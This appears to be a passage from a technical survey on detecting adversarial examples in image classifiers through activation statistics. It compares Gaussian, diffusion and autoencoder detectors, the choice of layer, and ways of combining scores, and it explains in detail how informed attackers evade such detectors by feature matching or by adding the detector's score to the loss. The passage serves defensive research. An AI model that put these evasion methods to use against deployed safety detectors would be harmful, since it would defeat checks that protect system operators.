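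Ding and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern when they trained diffusion models of different sizes, learning rates and training times on DINOv2 activations. The models that gave ordinary activations a higher likelihood were also better at detecting unfamiliar images. So improving the likelihood can help when the activations already separate the two kinds of image well. But the experiment used only DINOv2 activations and no attacks, so the opposite could still be true for other activations or for adversarial examples.

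### Diffusion models of activations

A diffusion model removes noise by predicting it, and from these predictions one can build a smooth path that carries an activation z₀ to a point z_T, where clean data follow a Gaussian. The log-likelihood is

log p(z₀) = log p(z_T) + ∫ ∇·g(z_t, t) dt,

where g is the velocity along the path and the integral runs from the start to the end. This is the change-of-variables formula for a continuous flow, with the integral in place of the determinant.

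Järve and colleagues compared this approach with simpler densities on the penultimate activations of a ResNet-18. The table shows the AUROC for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, which are the harder kind to detect.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 59.6 | 55.3 | 50.7 |
| Gaussian mixture | 62.9 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Single Gaussian | 69.2 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
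| Diffusion, full likelihood | 87.3 | 76.2 | 52.2 |
| Diffusion, density of z_T only | 89.4 | 75.9 | 59.1 |
| Diffusion, noise prediction by class | 87.7 | 79.5 | 80.9 |

The diffusion likelihoods do far better than the Gaussian on the CIFAR datasets but far worse on ImageNet, where Järve and colleagues suspect their model was too small or poorly trained. Their Gaussian is also a weak baseline, because it ignores correlations between units and does not treat the classes separately. RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis detector, scored 89.8% on CIFAR-10 and 82.6% on ImageNet. Fitting the diffusion model took more than three hours on a GPU for each CIFAR dataset, while fitting the Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop CPU.

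The method in the last row of the table uses the same diffusion models but does not compute a likelihood. It takes the classifier's five most likely classes, measures how well the diffusion model predicts added noise when conditioned on each class, and checks whether one class clearly gives the best prediction. On ImageNet, this raised the AUROC from 52.2% to 80.9%, so the diffusion model had evidently learned something useful about the activations that its likelihood did not reflect.

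With larger networks, Ding and colleagues found little or no gain over the Mahalanobis distance. They trained diffusion models on activations from six classifiers, with ImageNet as the ordinary data, and gave the models the class each classifier had predicted. On a vision transformer, the average AUROC over four unfamiliar datasets was 96.4% for the diffusion model and 96.0% for the Mahalanobis distance. On the other five classifiers, the diffusion model scored 0.2 to 4.2 points lower. They suggest that the diffusion model may need to be larger to handle the higher-dimensional activations of convolutional networks.

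Reconstruction error can also fail in diffusion models. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out in *DUO* that these models may rebuild unfamiliar inputs as accurately as familiar ones, or more accurately. *DUO* therefore combines the error with a measure of how sensitive the model's internal features are, and reports an average AUROC about 6 points above the strongest alternatives. An autoencoder fitted to activations could have the same weakness. If it is flexible enough to rebuild an adversarial activation accurately, the error will be small and the detector will miss the attack.

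## Which layers give the most signal?

A detector can find an attack only if the attack leaves a trace in the layers that the detector reads. Early layers may show one because they respond to fine texture, and an attack may create textures that are rare in photographs. Late layers are also worth reading because they must change for the attack to change the label.

Wójcik and colleagues expected late layers to be better, because a small change can grow from layer to layer. But what matters is the size of the shift relative to the clean spread. If a score follows a Gaussian and an attack moves its mean by d standard deviations without changing its spread, then

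AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard Gaussian below t. A shift of one standard deviation gives 76%, and a shift of two gives 92%. A layer that doubles both the shift and the clean spread leaves the AUROC where it was.

### Results layer by layer

The groups of Wójcik, Lee and Craighero each compared layers, using different scores. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2019) compared them using three kinds of Gaussian model. All four groups first had to reduce the number of activation values, because a convolutional layer outputs each of its features at every position in the image.

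| Study | Networks | Attacks | Score for each layer | How the activations shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wójcik and colleagues | ResNet, DenseNet | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, C&W, PGD | reconstruction error, latent norm | autoencoder with a 64-number code |
| Lee and colleagues | DenseNet | DeepFool | Mahalanobis distance | average over all positions |
| Craighero and colleagues | ResNet, DenseNet | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, C&W | Mahalanobis distance, LID, one-class support vector machine | average over all positions |
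| Ahuja and colleagues | small MNIST network, ResNet, DenseNet | FGSM | Gaussian or mixture density | partial averaging, then principal components |

Wójcik and colleagues gave the scores from every layer to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and measured how much it relied on each layer. An early layer mattered most for detecting FGSM, and the last two blocks mattered most for the other attacks. They suggest that FGSM quickly pushes activations away from the clean ones, while DeepFool, C&W and PGD keep them close for several layers.

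The paper's main text puts the best layer for FGSM after the first block, while its appendix puts it in the second block. Both probably refer to the same layer. The DenseNet has three blocks but four autoencoders, and the second autoencoder takes its input from layer 34 of 100, just after the first block ends.

Craighero and colleagues computed the AUROC of each layer's score separately. On DenseNet, the middle layers were best against FGSM on all three datasets, and the last layer was best against BIM. The best layer against DeepFool and C&W depended on the dataset. On ResNet, the last layer was best against DeepFool, while the second and fourth were usually best against the other attacks. The "fourth" layer may be the last one, since the paper numbers the ResNet's five layers from 0.

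Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on adversarial examples and attached it to a ResNet. The best place to attach it also varied with the attack, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

### The density model can change the ranking

Ahuja and colleagues count layers from the output, so layer 0 is the closest to it. On each of the last three layers, they compared Gaussians that share a covariance matrix across all classes, as in Lee and colleagues' detector, with a separate Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians for each class. The table gives the AUROC for detecting FGSM examples, in per cent.

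| Network | Layer | Shared covariance | One Gaussian per class | Mixture per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | last | 84.4 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| | second to last | 66.8 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| | third to last | 62.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | last | 87.9 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| | second to last | 91.8 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| | third to last | 91.8 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | last | 83.6 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
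| | second to last | 90.3 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| | third to last | 80.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

On MNIST, a shared covariance makes the last layer look best by a wide margin, but with separate Gaussians the third-to-last layer is best. The shared covariance fit that layer too poorly to pick up its signal. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the link between softmax and a shared covariance applies at most to the end of the network, so there is no reason to expect a shared covariance in the inner layers.

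The ranking can also change in the other direction. In a test on a video classifier, an attack that added a 4-pixel border to each frame reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 4.2%. With a shared covariance, the AUROC was 83.2% on the logits and 91.7% on the layer before them. With separate Gaussians, it was 99.4% on the logits and 92.3% on the layer before, so which layer is best depends on the density model.

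Mixtures improve only slightly on separate Gaussians, averaging 90.0% over the nine rows against 89.3%, while the shared covariance averages 82.2%. When Ahuja and colleagues included their tests on unfamiliar images, mixtures did slightly worse than separate Gaussians on the two inner layers. They suggest that a mixture has too many parameters to estimate reliably from limited data. They chose the number of components with a criterion that penalises extra ones. This may have led to a single Gaussian in the DenseNet's third-to-last layer, where the two methods score the same.

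One of the ResNet rows may be a copying error. The second-to-last and third-to-last layers have identical scores for the first two models, on both FGSM and two sets of unfamiliar images, and two different layers are unlikely to match so exactly.

### The disagreement over DeepFool

Lee and colleagues found that early blocks of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 often detected DeepFool examples better than the last block did. Wójcik and colleagues created their test images by the same procedure but found the last layers most informative on both DenseNet and ResNet.

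The type of network explains part of the disagreement. Craighero and colleagues applied the same scores, averaging and attack to both networks, and the last layer was clearly favoured only on ResNet. DenseNet passes each layer's output directly to all later layers in the same block, which may affect which layers retain a trace of the attack, but none of these studies tested that. Lee and colleagues describe the overall trends on ResNet as similar to those on DenseNet. However, three of the four comparisons in their figure use unfamiliar images, so the remark may not apply to DeepFool. The type of network can't explain why Wójcik and colleagues preferred late layers on DenseNet.

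Averaging over positions could help or hurt detection in early layers. If a feature has 1,024 positions that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/32. An attack that adds 0.1 at every position is undetectable at any single position but shifts the average by 3.2 standard deviations. An attack that adds 0.1 at only ten positions shifts the average by 0.03 standard deviations, which is undetectable. Real positions are correlated, so averaging helps less against the first attack than this calculation suggests. Craighero and colleagues also averaged over positions and still found the last ResNet layer best, so averaging does not always favour early layers.

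Another difference is that Lee and colleagues measure distance from class means, while the autoencoders ignore the classes. LID ignores them too, but in Craighero and colleagues' ResNet tests, the same layer seems to have been the most useful against DeepFool for both LID and the Mahalanobis distance. So using class means does not by itself lead to a preference for early layers.

Whether a detector uses distance or reconstruction error doesn't consistently determine which layers work best either. *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) reports that its reconstruction-error detector did best on "top and middle layers", whereas LID and the Mahalanobis distance usually use the bottom ones. The paper explains that low-level features such as edges and colours are more sensitive to attacks, which makes sense only if "top" means closest to the image. Reconstruction error would then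 favour early layers and distance would favour late ones, the reverse of what Wójcik et al. and Lee et al. found. The paper's layer comparison also used detectors for PGD rather than DeepFool.

Finally, the two groups measured different things, layer importance in a random forest and AUROC for a single layer. A random forest divides importance between layers that carry the same information, and it can use a layer where attacks produce unusually low scores. A single-layer AUROC does neither, so the most important layer in a forest may not have the highest AUROC.

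The experiments show that the best layer changes with the network and the dataset when everything else stays the same. They can't separate the effects of averaging, class means, reconstruction error and the way of measuring importance, because Wójcik and colleagues' set-up differs from Lee and colleagues' in all four. Separating them would require computing both scores on the same network, with and without averaging, and reporting an AUROC for every layer.

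### Which directions within a layer matter

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, examined a single layer to learn why the detector works so well despite assuming that all classes share a covariance matrix. They doubted this assumption because penultimate activations tend to spread out from the origin in a different direction for each class.

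The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over principal components, the directions in which the data vary independently:

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_n²/λ_n.

Here yᵢ is the activation's distance from the mean along component i, and λᵢ is the variance along that component. Each term averages about 1 on clean data, even when λᵢ is small. In a layer with 512 units, the nine components with the most variance therefore contribute only about 9 to an average total of 512.

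Those nine components are nearly all that the classifier needs. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a simple classifier that used only the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. Using only the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Nine is also the largest number of directions that the means of ten classes can span.

For detection, the result was the opposite. With house numbers from SVHN as the abnormal images, the full distance gave an AUROC of 93.9%, the last 503 components alone gave 94.1%, and the first nine alone gave 88.1%. Fitting a single Gaussian to all classes together also gave 93.9%. The detector therefore relied mostly on information that the classifier barely uses, as Li and Li had found with adversarial images.

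The evidence from attacks is more mixed. Kamoi and Kobayashi compared the usual detector with the single Gaussian, combining all layers and tuning each detector on the attack used for the test. On FGSM and BIM, the two detectors' AUROCs were within about a point of each other. On DeepFool, removing class information lowered the average AUROC over six combinations of network and dataset from 88.1% to 85.0%. Most of this drop came from the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the AUROC fell from 85.3% to 73.5%.

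Craighero and colleagues provide more direct evidence that low-variance directions help detect attacks. Before fitting their support vector machine, they rescale every principal component to the same variance. For C&W attacks on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, this raised the AUROC from 82.6% to 90.2%.

In their comparison, Ahuja and colleagues kept only the components that together explained 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions. This made the covariance matrices easier to estimate, but it may also have discarded some of the directions where attacks are most visible.

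The pattern may not hold for every kind of network. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested networks trained to compare images by distance instead of assigning them to fixed classes. On one pair of handwritten-character datasets, Euclidean distance detected unfamiliar images better than Mahalanobis distance, with AUROCs of 84.7% and 80.3% for one such network. For an ordinary classifier with the same layers, Euclidean distance scored 47.5% and Mahalanobis distance 80.7%.

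### Combining the scores

Since no layer is always best, most detectors combine the scores of several, usually with weights that logistic regression learns from labelled clean and adversarial images. Lee and colleagues argue that this protects the detector from poor layers, because their weights end up near zero. But a layer that is poor for one attack may be the best for another. On DenseNet, the weights learned from FGSM images are largest for the middle layers, while BIM images are easiest to detect in the last layer.

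Craighero and colleagues' results show how much it helps to know the attack when tuning a detector. The table gives the AUROC on DeepFool in per cent, averaged over their six combinations of network and dataset. The tuning covers the layer weights and each detector's other settings.

| Detector | Tuned on DeepFool | Tuned on FGSM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 83.0 | 71.5 | −11.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1 | 80.0 | −8.2 |
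| One-class support vector machine | 88.3 | 83.1 | −5.2 |
| All three combined | 90.6 | 81.4 | −9.3 |

The combined detector is the best of the four when the attack is known, but does worse than the support vector machine when it isn't. It has at least 12 weights to fit, three for each layer, so it can adapt more closely to FGSM. With a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, its AUROC on BIM dropped from 99.5% when the attack was known to 60.3% when it wasn't.

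Choosing a single layer by how well it detects attacks has the same problem, even if the density model uses only clean images. Chance also adds a smaller bias. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, an AUROC of 70% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If five layers are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.4 points better than it is. Testing on new images removes this bias, but only testing on new attacks shows how much the choice depended on the attack.

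A defender can combine layers without using any attacks, for example by ranking each layer's score against that layer's scores on clean images and flagging an image if any rank is extreme. The thresholds then have to be stricter, because every layer adds false alarms. Four independent layers that each flag 5% of clean images would together flag 18.5%. To keep the total at 5%, each layer could flag only about 1.3%. This method treats all layers alike, so it loses some performance on a known attack, but the defender doesn't have to guess which attack will come.

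### Checking whether the layers agree

A detector can also compare layers with each other. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, started by measuring how perturbations grow through a network. For an image x and an altered copy x′, they computed the change in each layer's activation and its amplification from one layer to the next:

dₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ and Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ,

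where Dₖ is the number of units in layer k. They then used harmless alterations to set a normal upper limit on the amplification between each pair of layers.

Averaged over 12 combinations of dataset and network, 87.5% of attacks exceeded the limit in at least one layer, compared with 3.6% of harmless alterations. The 3.6% is low partly because harmless alterations were used to set the limits. For attacks, the largest amplification made up 70% of the total on average, so perturbations grow unevenly and a detector that reads only one layer can easily miss the jump. A large Aₖ can also mean that the change in the earlier layer was unusually small, so a defender can't use amplification alone to choose which layer to read.

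These measurements require the original image, which a detector doesn't have. Yun and colleagues therefore train small networks on clean images to predict the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. If the prediction errors for n layers are e₁, …, eₙ, the score is

(log n − H) · log((e₁ + … + eₙ)/n),

where H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax. H equals log n when all the errors are the same, and is close to zero when one is much larger than the rest. With four layers, errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give a score of zero. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average but give 0.78.

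The score can detect an activation that looks ordinary in its own layer but doesn't fit the last one, which a separate density model for each layer would miss. A second score measures how much the classifier's output changes under small learned alterations of the image, relative to the change in its hidden activations. The detector ranks each score against the scores of clean images, converts the ranks to values on a standard Gaussian, and adds their squares. Yun and colleagues report strong results for this clean-only detector against standard attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

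### Moving a detector to another network

Detectors depend on a particular network's activations, so they don't carry over to a different network. The detector in *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses activations from four layers, averages each layer over all positions, and converts each average to a vector of 128 numbers. A small neural network trained on clean and adversarial images then takes as input the four vectors and their similarities to each other.

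Vashagh and Razavi-Far moved this detector between two sizes of ResNet and from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, a compact network with a different design. Without adaptation, its AUROC averaged 29.9%. The attacks were also designed to lower the detector's score, which may help explain why the average is so far below 50%. Even between the two ResNets, the AUROC was only 44.4% in one direction and 31.1% in the other.

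Adapting the detector worked much better. Its final part was kept fixed, and only the steps that convert the new network's activations were trained, using the old network's activations on the same image as a guide. This raised the average AUROC to 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a new detector trained from scratch. But with only 1% of the training data, training from scratch was better, reaching 78.9% compared with 76.4% for adaptation. The adapted detector also requires running both the old and new networks on every image.

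Gaussian detectors are easier to move to a new network, since a defender can fit new means and covariances from clean images alone. Layer weights learned from attack examples are harder to replace. The best layers may have changed, so the defender has to attack the new network and learn the weights again.

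## Can an attacker who knows the detector evade it?

An attacker who knows the detector can usually evade it. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors, including one based on kernel density, and evaded all of them. On CIFAR-10, the altered images still looked the same as the originals. An attacker can add the detector's score to the loss that the attack minimises. Another method, feature matching, alters the image until its activations match those of a clean image from another class.

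### Adding the detector's score to the loss

Suppose that a detector flags an image x′ if its suspicion score S(x′) exceeds a threshold τ. The C&W attack then needs one extra term:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · [g(x′) + max(S(x′) − τ, 0)].

As before, g pushes the image towards the target class. The new term pushes the score down until the detector accepts the image, and is zero from then on.

The two-unit Gaussian from earlier shows why this works so well. The clean activations of the target class have mean (0, 0) and standard deviations 1 and 0.1, and the detector flags anything with D² above 5.99. Suppose the classifier assigns this class whenever the first unit is below 3, and an ordinary attack moves an image's activation from (6, 0) to (2, 0.5). The detector flags the image because D² = 4 + 25 = 29. But the gradient of D² at that point is (4, 100), so gradient descent on the score changes almost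 only the second unit. At (2, 0), D² is 4 and the detector accepts the image, which is still misclassified because the classifier's decision depends only on the first unit.

In a real network, each pixel affects many units, so the correction is less precise. Still, attacks leave their clearest traces in the directions where clean activations vary least, and following the score's gradient corrects those directions first. Li and Li abandoned their detector for this reason. Carlini and Wagner showed the same weakness in a detector that looked for unusual values in the low-variance principal components of MNIST pixels. They restricted their attack to the high-variance components, and the detector missed the resulting adversarial examples.

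Carlini and Wagner attacked the kernel density detector by using the negative logarithm of the density as S and setting τ to its median over the training images. Their adversarial images therefore had to have a higher density than half of the training images, which is much stricter than any threshold a defender could use. They first ran the ordinary C&W attack, then lowered the detector's score starting from the resulting image, so that each phase could have its own value of c. To save time, they computed the density from a random sample of 100 training images.

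The attack succeeded on MNIST, but the mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough that people can begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10, the detector already failed against the ordinary C&W attack, scoring 80% of the adversarial images as more likely than their originals. Carlini and Wagner suggest that kernel density does better on MNIST because it acts much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a closely related method had already worked as a defence there.

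This kind of attack makes AUROC misleading. Suppose 95% of clean images score below the detector's threshold, and every attack image scores just below it too. The detector catches none of the attack images, yet its AUROC is about 95%, because each one scores higher than about 95% of clean images. The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate doesn't have this problem.

### Matching another image's activations

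With feature matching, the attacker doesn't need the detector's score at all. The attacker picks a clean image x\* from another class and, within the perturbation budget, alters x to minimise

‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x\*)‖².

Each layer computes its output from the one before, so if x′ and x\* have exactly the same activations at layer k, all their later activations match too. The classifier then gives x′ the label of x\*, and any score computed from layer k onwards is the same for both images, whether it is a Gaussian density, a reconstruction error or a flow's likelihood. A detector based on such scores can flag x′ only if it would also flag x\*, and an attacker who knows the detector can choose an x\* that it accepts.

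In practice, the match is only approximate. If the score has Lipschitz constant L as a function of zₖ, the two scores differ by at most L times the remaining distance. This bound can be loose for a detector that is sensitive to low-variance directions. In the Gaussian example, missing the mean by 0.5 in the second unit adds 25 to D². An attacker who knows the detector can account for this sensitivity by measuring the mismatch in units of the clean activations' spread.

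The argument doesn't cover layers before k. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but a ResNet's penultimate layer may have only 512, so many different images can share nearly the same penultimate activation. An early layer with 64 features at each of 1,024 positions outputs 65,536 values, and matching all of them would usually mean reproducing x\* itself, which the budget rules out. The early activations of x′ therefore still resemble those of x, possibly with traces of the perturbation.

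A defender can use this by also reading early layers, or by checking whether the layers agree. Yun and colleagues' detector predicts earlier activations from the last hidden layer, so in principle it could catch an image whose late activations resemble an airplane's and whose early ones resemble a bird's. To evade it, the attacker would have to match the late layers' activations and also add the early layers' scores to the loss.

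### A generative classifier defeated through its features

In 2019, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma proposed a classifier that combines a generative model of activations with a detection step. Tramèr and colleagues later defeated it on CIFAR-10 by feature matching.

The CIFAR-10 version first passes the image through an existing VGG network and takes the activations Φ of an intermediate layer. It then applies a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a distribution over codes instead of a single code. The most robust version assumes that a hidden code η generates both the activations and the label y:

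p(Φ, y, η) = p(η) · p(y | η) · p(Φ | η).

To classify an image, the model tries each class k in turn. The encoder takes Φ and k and outputs a mean and a spread, and the model draws ten codes from that distribution. One decoder rebuilds the activations from each code, and another predicts the label. Each code then gets the score

−(reconstruction error) − (label error for class k) + log p(η) − log q(η | Φ, k),

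where q is the encoder's distribution. The logit of class k is the logarithm of the average of exp(score) over the ten codes. The detection step compares the resulting class probabilities with the average probabilities for training images of the same class, and rejects the image if the two differ too much. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare distributions.

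Standard attacks such as PGD and C&W had done poorly against this classifier. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because its accuracy stayed above zero even at very large perturbation budgets, including ε = 0.5 on MNIST. With that budget an attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey and erase the digit, so apparent resistance suggests that the attack isn't working properly.

The first attack, which used random perturbations, lowered accuracy on MNIST below 50% after a few thousand tries per image. It worked because the random codes made the model misclassify even untouched test images with a probability of 5% to 10%, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the model misclassified it.

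The attackers compared the four terms of the score and found that only the label error differed much between classes. They ran PGD on that term alone, using 100 codes instead of ten to average out the randomness. This reduced accuracy to below 5% on both datasets. Although the attack was not designed to evade the detection step, that step caught only 10% of the CIFAR-10 images and 20% of the MNIST images.

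Fooling the detection step as well was harder. Minimising the KL divergence directly was slow and didn't work. Matching the label decoder's output to its output for a clean image of another class succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues then noticed that they could more simply match the VGG activations Φ themselves. With ε = 8/255, this attack fooled both the classifier and the detection step on 100% of images.

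The encoder, decoders and detection step all receive the image only through Φ, so the attacker needs only the VGG network and can ignore the VAE. A more accurate generative model of the same activations would not have helped.

The MNIST version works directly on pixels, so an attacker can't use this shortcut. Each attack image succeeded against it with 90% probability. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random codes, a PGD attack that stopped as soon as the image also evaded the detection step succeeded 100% of the time.

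### I-defender on the network under attack

Zheng and Hong scored the images from their transfer test on both the CIFAR-10 network used to generate them and the separately trained copy. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. A larger α gives the detector's density more weight in the attack's loss.

| Attack | α | Network attacked | Separate copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ε = 0.013 | 0.001 | 76.5 | 85.2 |
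| | 1 | 59.6 | 83.9 |
| BIM, ε = 0.0085 | 0.001 | 74.5 | 86.1 |
| | 1 | 63.6 | 85.7 |
| BIM, L2 version, ε = 0.47 | 0.001 | 75.8 | 86.2 |
| | 1 | 72.0 | 85.6 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.075 | 0.001 | 93.6 | 94.5 |
| | 1 | 93.4 | 94.5 |

The scores on the attacked network measure how well I-defender detects an informed attacker's examples. At ε = 0.013, it does not do much better than guessing. The scores near 84% on the separate copy apply only if the attacker doesn't have the real network. FGSM barely benefits from the extra term, probably because it takes a single large step and can't correct the activations afterwards.

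Even 59.6% may be too favourable to I-defender. Zheng and Hong ran the iterative attacks for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues, examining another defence tested with ten steps, thought that was unlikely to be enough to find the strongest perturbation. Zheng and Hong also don't report how often these images fooled the classifier, so it is unclear how much lowering the detector's score reduced the attack's success against the classifier.

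On ImageNet, Zheng and Hong give results only for the separate copy, where the attacks barely transferred, so there is no informed-attacker figure.

### Direct attacks on the Mahalanobis detector

Lee and colleagues tested their own detector with full knowledge of its parameters. They searched for images with the smallest possible Mahalanobis distance to a target class, first at the penultimate layer and then at the end of every block. The resulting images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the target class. The detector still separated them from CIFAR-10 images better than competing detectors did, and they concluded that it was robust.

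This test is much easier for the detector than a real attack. An attacker would start from a photograph, whose early activations are already ordinary, and would only have to move it across the decision boundary.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran that kind of attack on a ResNet-18, using 80 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255 and attacking each detector through its own score. The table shows the bypass rate, the percentage of successful adversarial images that the detector accepted at a false positive rate of about 5%. STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, and its images are larger than CIFAR-10's.

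| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Softmax confidence | 99.4 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the diagonal Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.55%, so attack images almost always scored as more typical than clean ones. The diagonal version ignores correlations between units. It is simpler than Lee and colleagues' detector, which uses the full covariance matrix and combines several layers.

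Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, attacked full covariance matrices, but with an unusual kind of image. The attack changes a picture so much that people can no longer recognise it, while the classifier keeps its original, correct label. To evade the detector, Borji minimised

classification loss + λ · (Mahalanobis distance),

while keeping the L2 size of the change at about 12.

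The detector flagged all of these CIFAR-10 images without the second term and none with λ = 0.001. At that setting, the classifier still kept the original label on every image. A version of the attack that targeted two layers at once also evaded detectors that used a shared covariance matrix and detectors that used a separate one for each class.

These images don't have to cross a decision boundary or stay within a small budget, so the results are only indirect evidence about ordinary adversarial examples. The attack kept the label on 77% of images when the weight λ was 0.05, but on only 11% when λ was 1, because the penalty overwhelmed the rest of the objective. A defender who tested only λ = 1 would have wrongly concluded that the detector was hard to evade.

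### Autoencoders and flows

Wójcik and colleagues tested their autoencoders, and von Baußnern and colleagues tested their flow, on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. The reported detection rates therefore don't show how well these models would work against an attacker who knows the detector.

There is little reason to expect autoencoders and normalizing flows to resist such an attacker better than Gaussians do. Reconstruction errors and flow likelihoods are differentiable, so an attacker can include them in the attack's loss, as Uesato and colleagues did with the likelihood of a PixelCNN. Wójcik and colleagues' detector trained only on clean examples uses an Isolation Forest, which gives no useful gradient, but the attacker can lower the reconstruction errors that the forest takes as input.

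Feature matching at the penultimate layer wouldn't be enough to evade either detector, because both also use earlier layers. The attacker would have to keep many scores normal at once, which may require a larger change to the image. How much larger would have to be measured experimentally.

### Larger distortions

A defender who accepts that evasion is possible can still try to force the attacker to make larger changes. On MNIST, kernel density detection raised the mean distortion by 86%, from 2.05 to 3.81. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, that increase means changing each pixel by about 14% of the range from black to white instead of 7%.

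The defences helped less on CIFAR-10. Evading Metzen and colleagues' detector took only 34% more distortion than fooling an undefended network. The most effective of the ten defences, based on dropout, raised the distortion about fivefold to 1.1. That is an average change of about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale across an image's 3,072 values, and Carlini and Wagner describe the images as still "entirely imperceptible". Even five times the distortion is hard to see because attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network need so little.

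### Secret parameters

Keeping the detector's parameters secret does little to stop an attacker who has the classifier. In one test on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker the other 5%. The attacker built a kernel density estimate from that 5% and evaded the real detector with no extra distortion. Borji's images likewise evaded a Mahalanobis detector fitted to data that the attack had never used. The attacker's and defender's detectors both estimate the distribution of the same network's activations, so any reasonable sample of images leads to a similar estimate.

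Keeping a trained detector network's parameters secret protects it only slightly. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Metzen and colleagues' detector on different halves of the data and attacked one of them. On MNIST, 84% of the resulting adversarial images also evaded the other copy. Raising the attack's confidence increased this to 98% but required 28% more distortion.

I-defender's scores near 84% depended on the attacker not knowing the classifier either, since separately trained networks can have very different activations. Zheng and Hong consider protection against attackers who don't have the parameters "sufficient for most application scenarios", but this protection doesn't help a defender who uses a publicly available classifier.

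Failed transfer attacks are also weak evidence of security. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best of these attacks typically succeed less than half the time. An attacker who can query the real system can do better with a decision-based attack, which needs only the final label for each query. Given enough queries, it can do as well as an attack that uses gradients. If the system reveals when it rejects an image, the attacker can treat rejection as one more label to avoid.

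### Randomness

Feinman and colleagues' dropout score measures how much the network's output varies when units switch off at random. The attacker can't know which units will be off. The score detected 75% of C&W images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about the detector.

Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack treated rejection as an extra class and ran C&W on the combined system. The detector still caught 60% of the images. The attack failed because the score depends on softmax probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of the constant c worked. Carlini and Wagner then sampled several fixed dropout patterns and searched for an image that all the resulting networks assigned to the target class, because the variance is low when the networks agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

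"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected: Bypassing Ten Detection Methods" describes dropout as the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken. An adversarial image has to fool many random versions of the network to evade this defence, so finding one is about as hard as finding an image that transfers to an unknown network. Randomness therefore gives the defender some of the benefit of a secret classifier, even when the attacker knows all the parameters.

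Odds-testing also relies on randomness, since it measures how an image's logits shift when random noise is added. Tramèr and colleagues split its score into two parts. The first is large when noise easily changes the label, as with C&W images, which lie close to the decision boundary. The second is large when the network is unusually confident, as with PGD images. Some clean images have ordinary values of both, so an attacker can aim for those values.

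Tramèr and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 8/255, so that each image's logits matched those of a random clean image from another class. The detector's designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Against this attack, it caught 17% of the images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten kinds. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the images, and all of them fooled the classifier.

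The designers had also tried averaging over noise, but they used PGD's usual loss, which keeps raising the network's confidence. Their attack produced images that were robust to noise, but the network classified them with conspicuously high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had passed an adaptive test by their own designers.

### Judging queries in batches

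A defender can also test many inputs together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of queries and a reference set of clean images could come from the same distribution. Its first statistic compares how widely the penultimate-layer activations spread in the two sets. Its second compares how the activations vary when Gaussian noise is added to each image several times. USAD combines both statistics and sets its threshold by repeatedly reshuffling the batch and the reference images, so that it flags at most 5% of clean batches.

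The informed attacker runs PGD with ε = 4/255 and also minimises the statistic used by the test it is trying to evade. The table shows the percentage of adversarial batches that each test detected with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Attacker | 10 queries | 20 queries | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | unaware | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | informed | 18.6 | 32.6 | 61.4 |
| Response to noise only | unaware | 48.6 | 82.8 | 100.0 |
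| | informed | 38.8 | 71.4 | 91.4 |
| USAD | unaware | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
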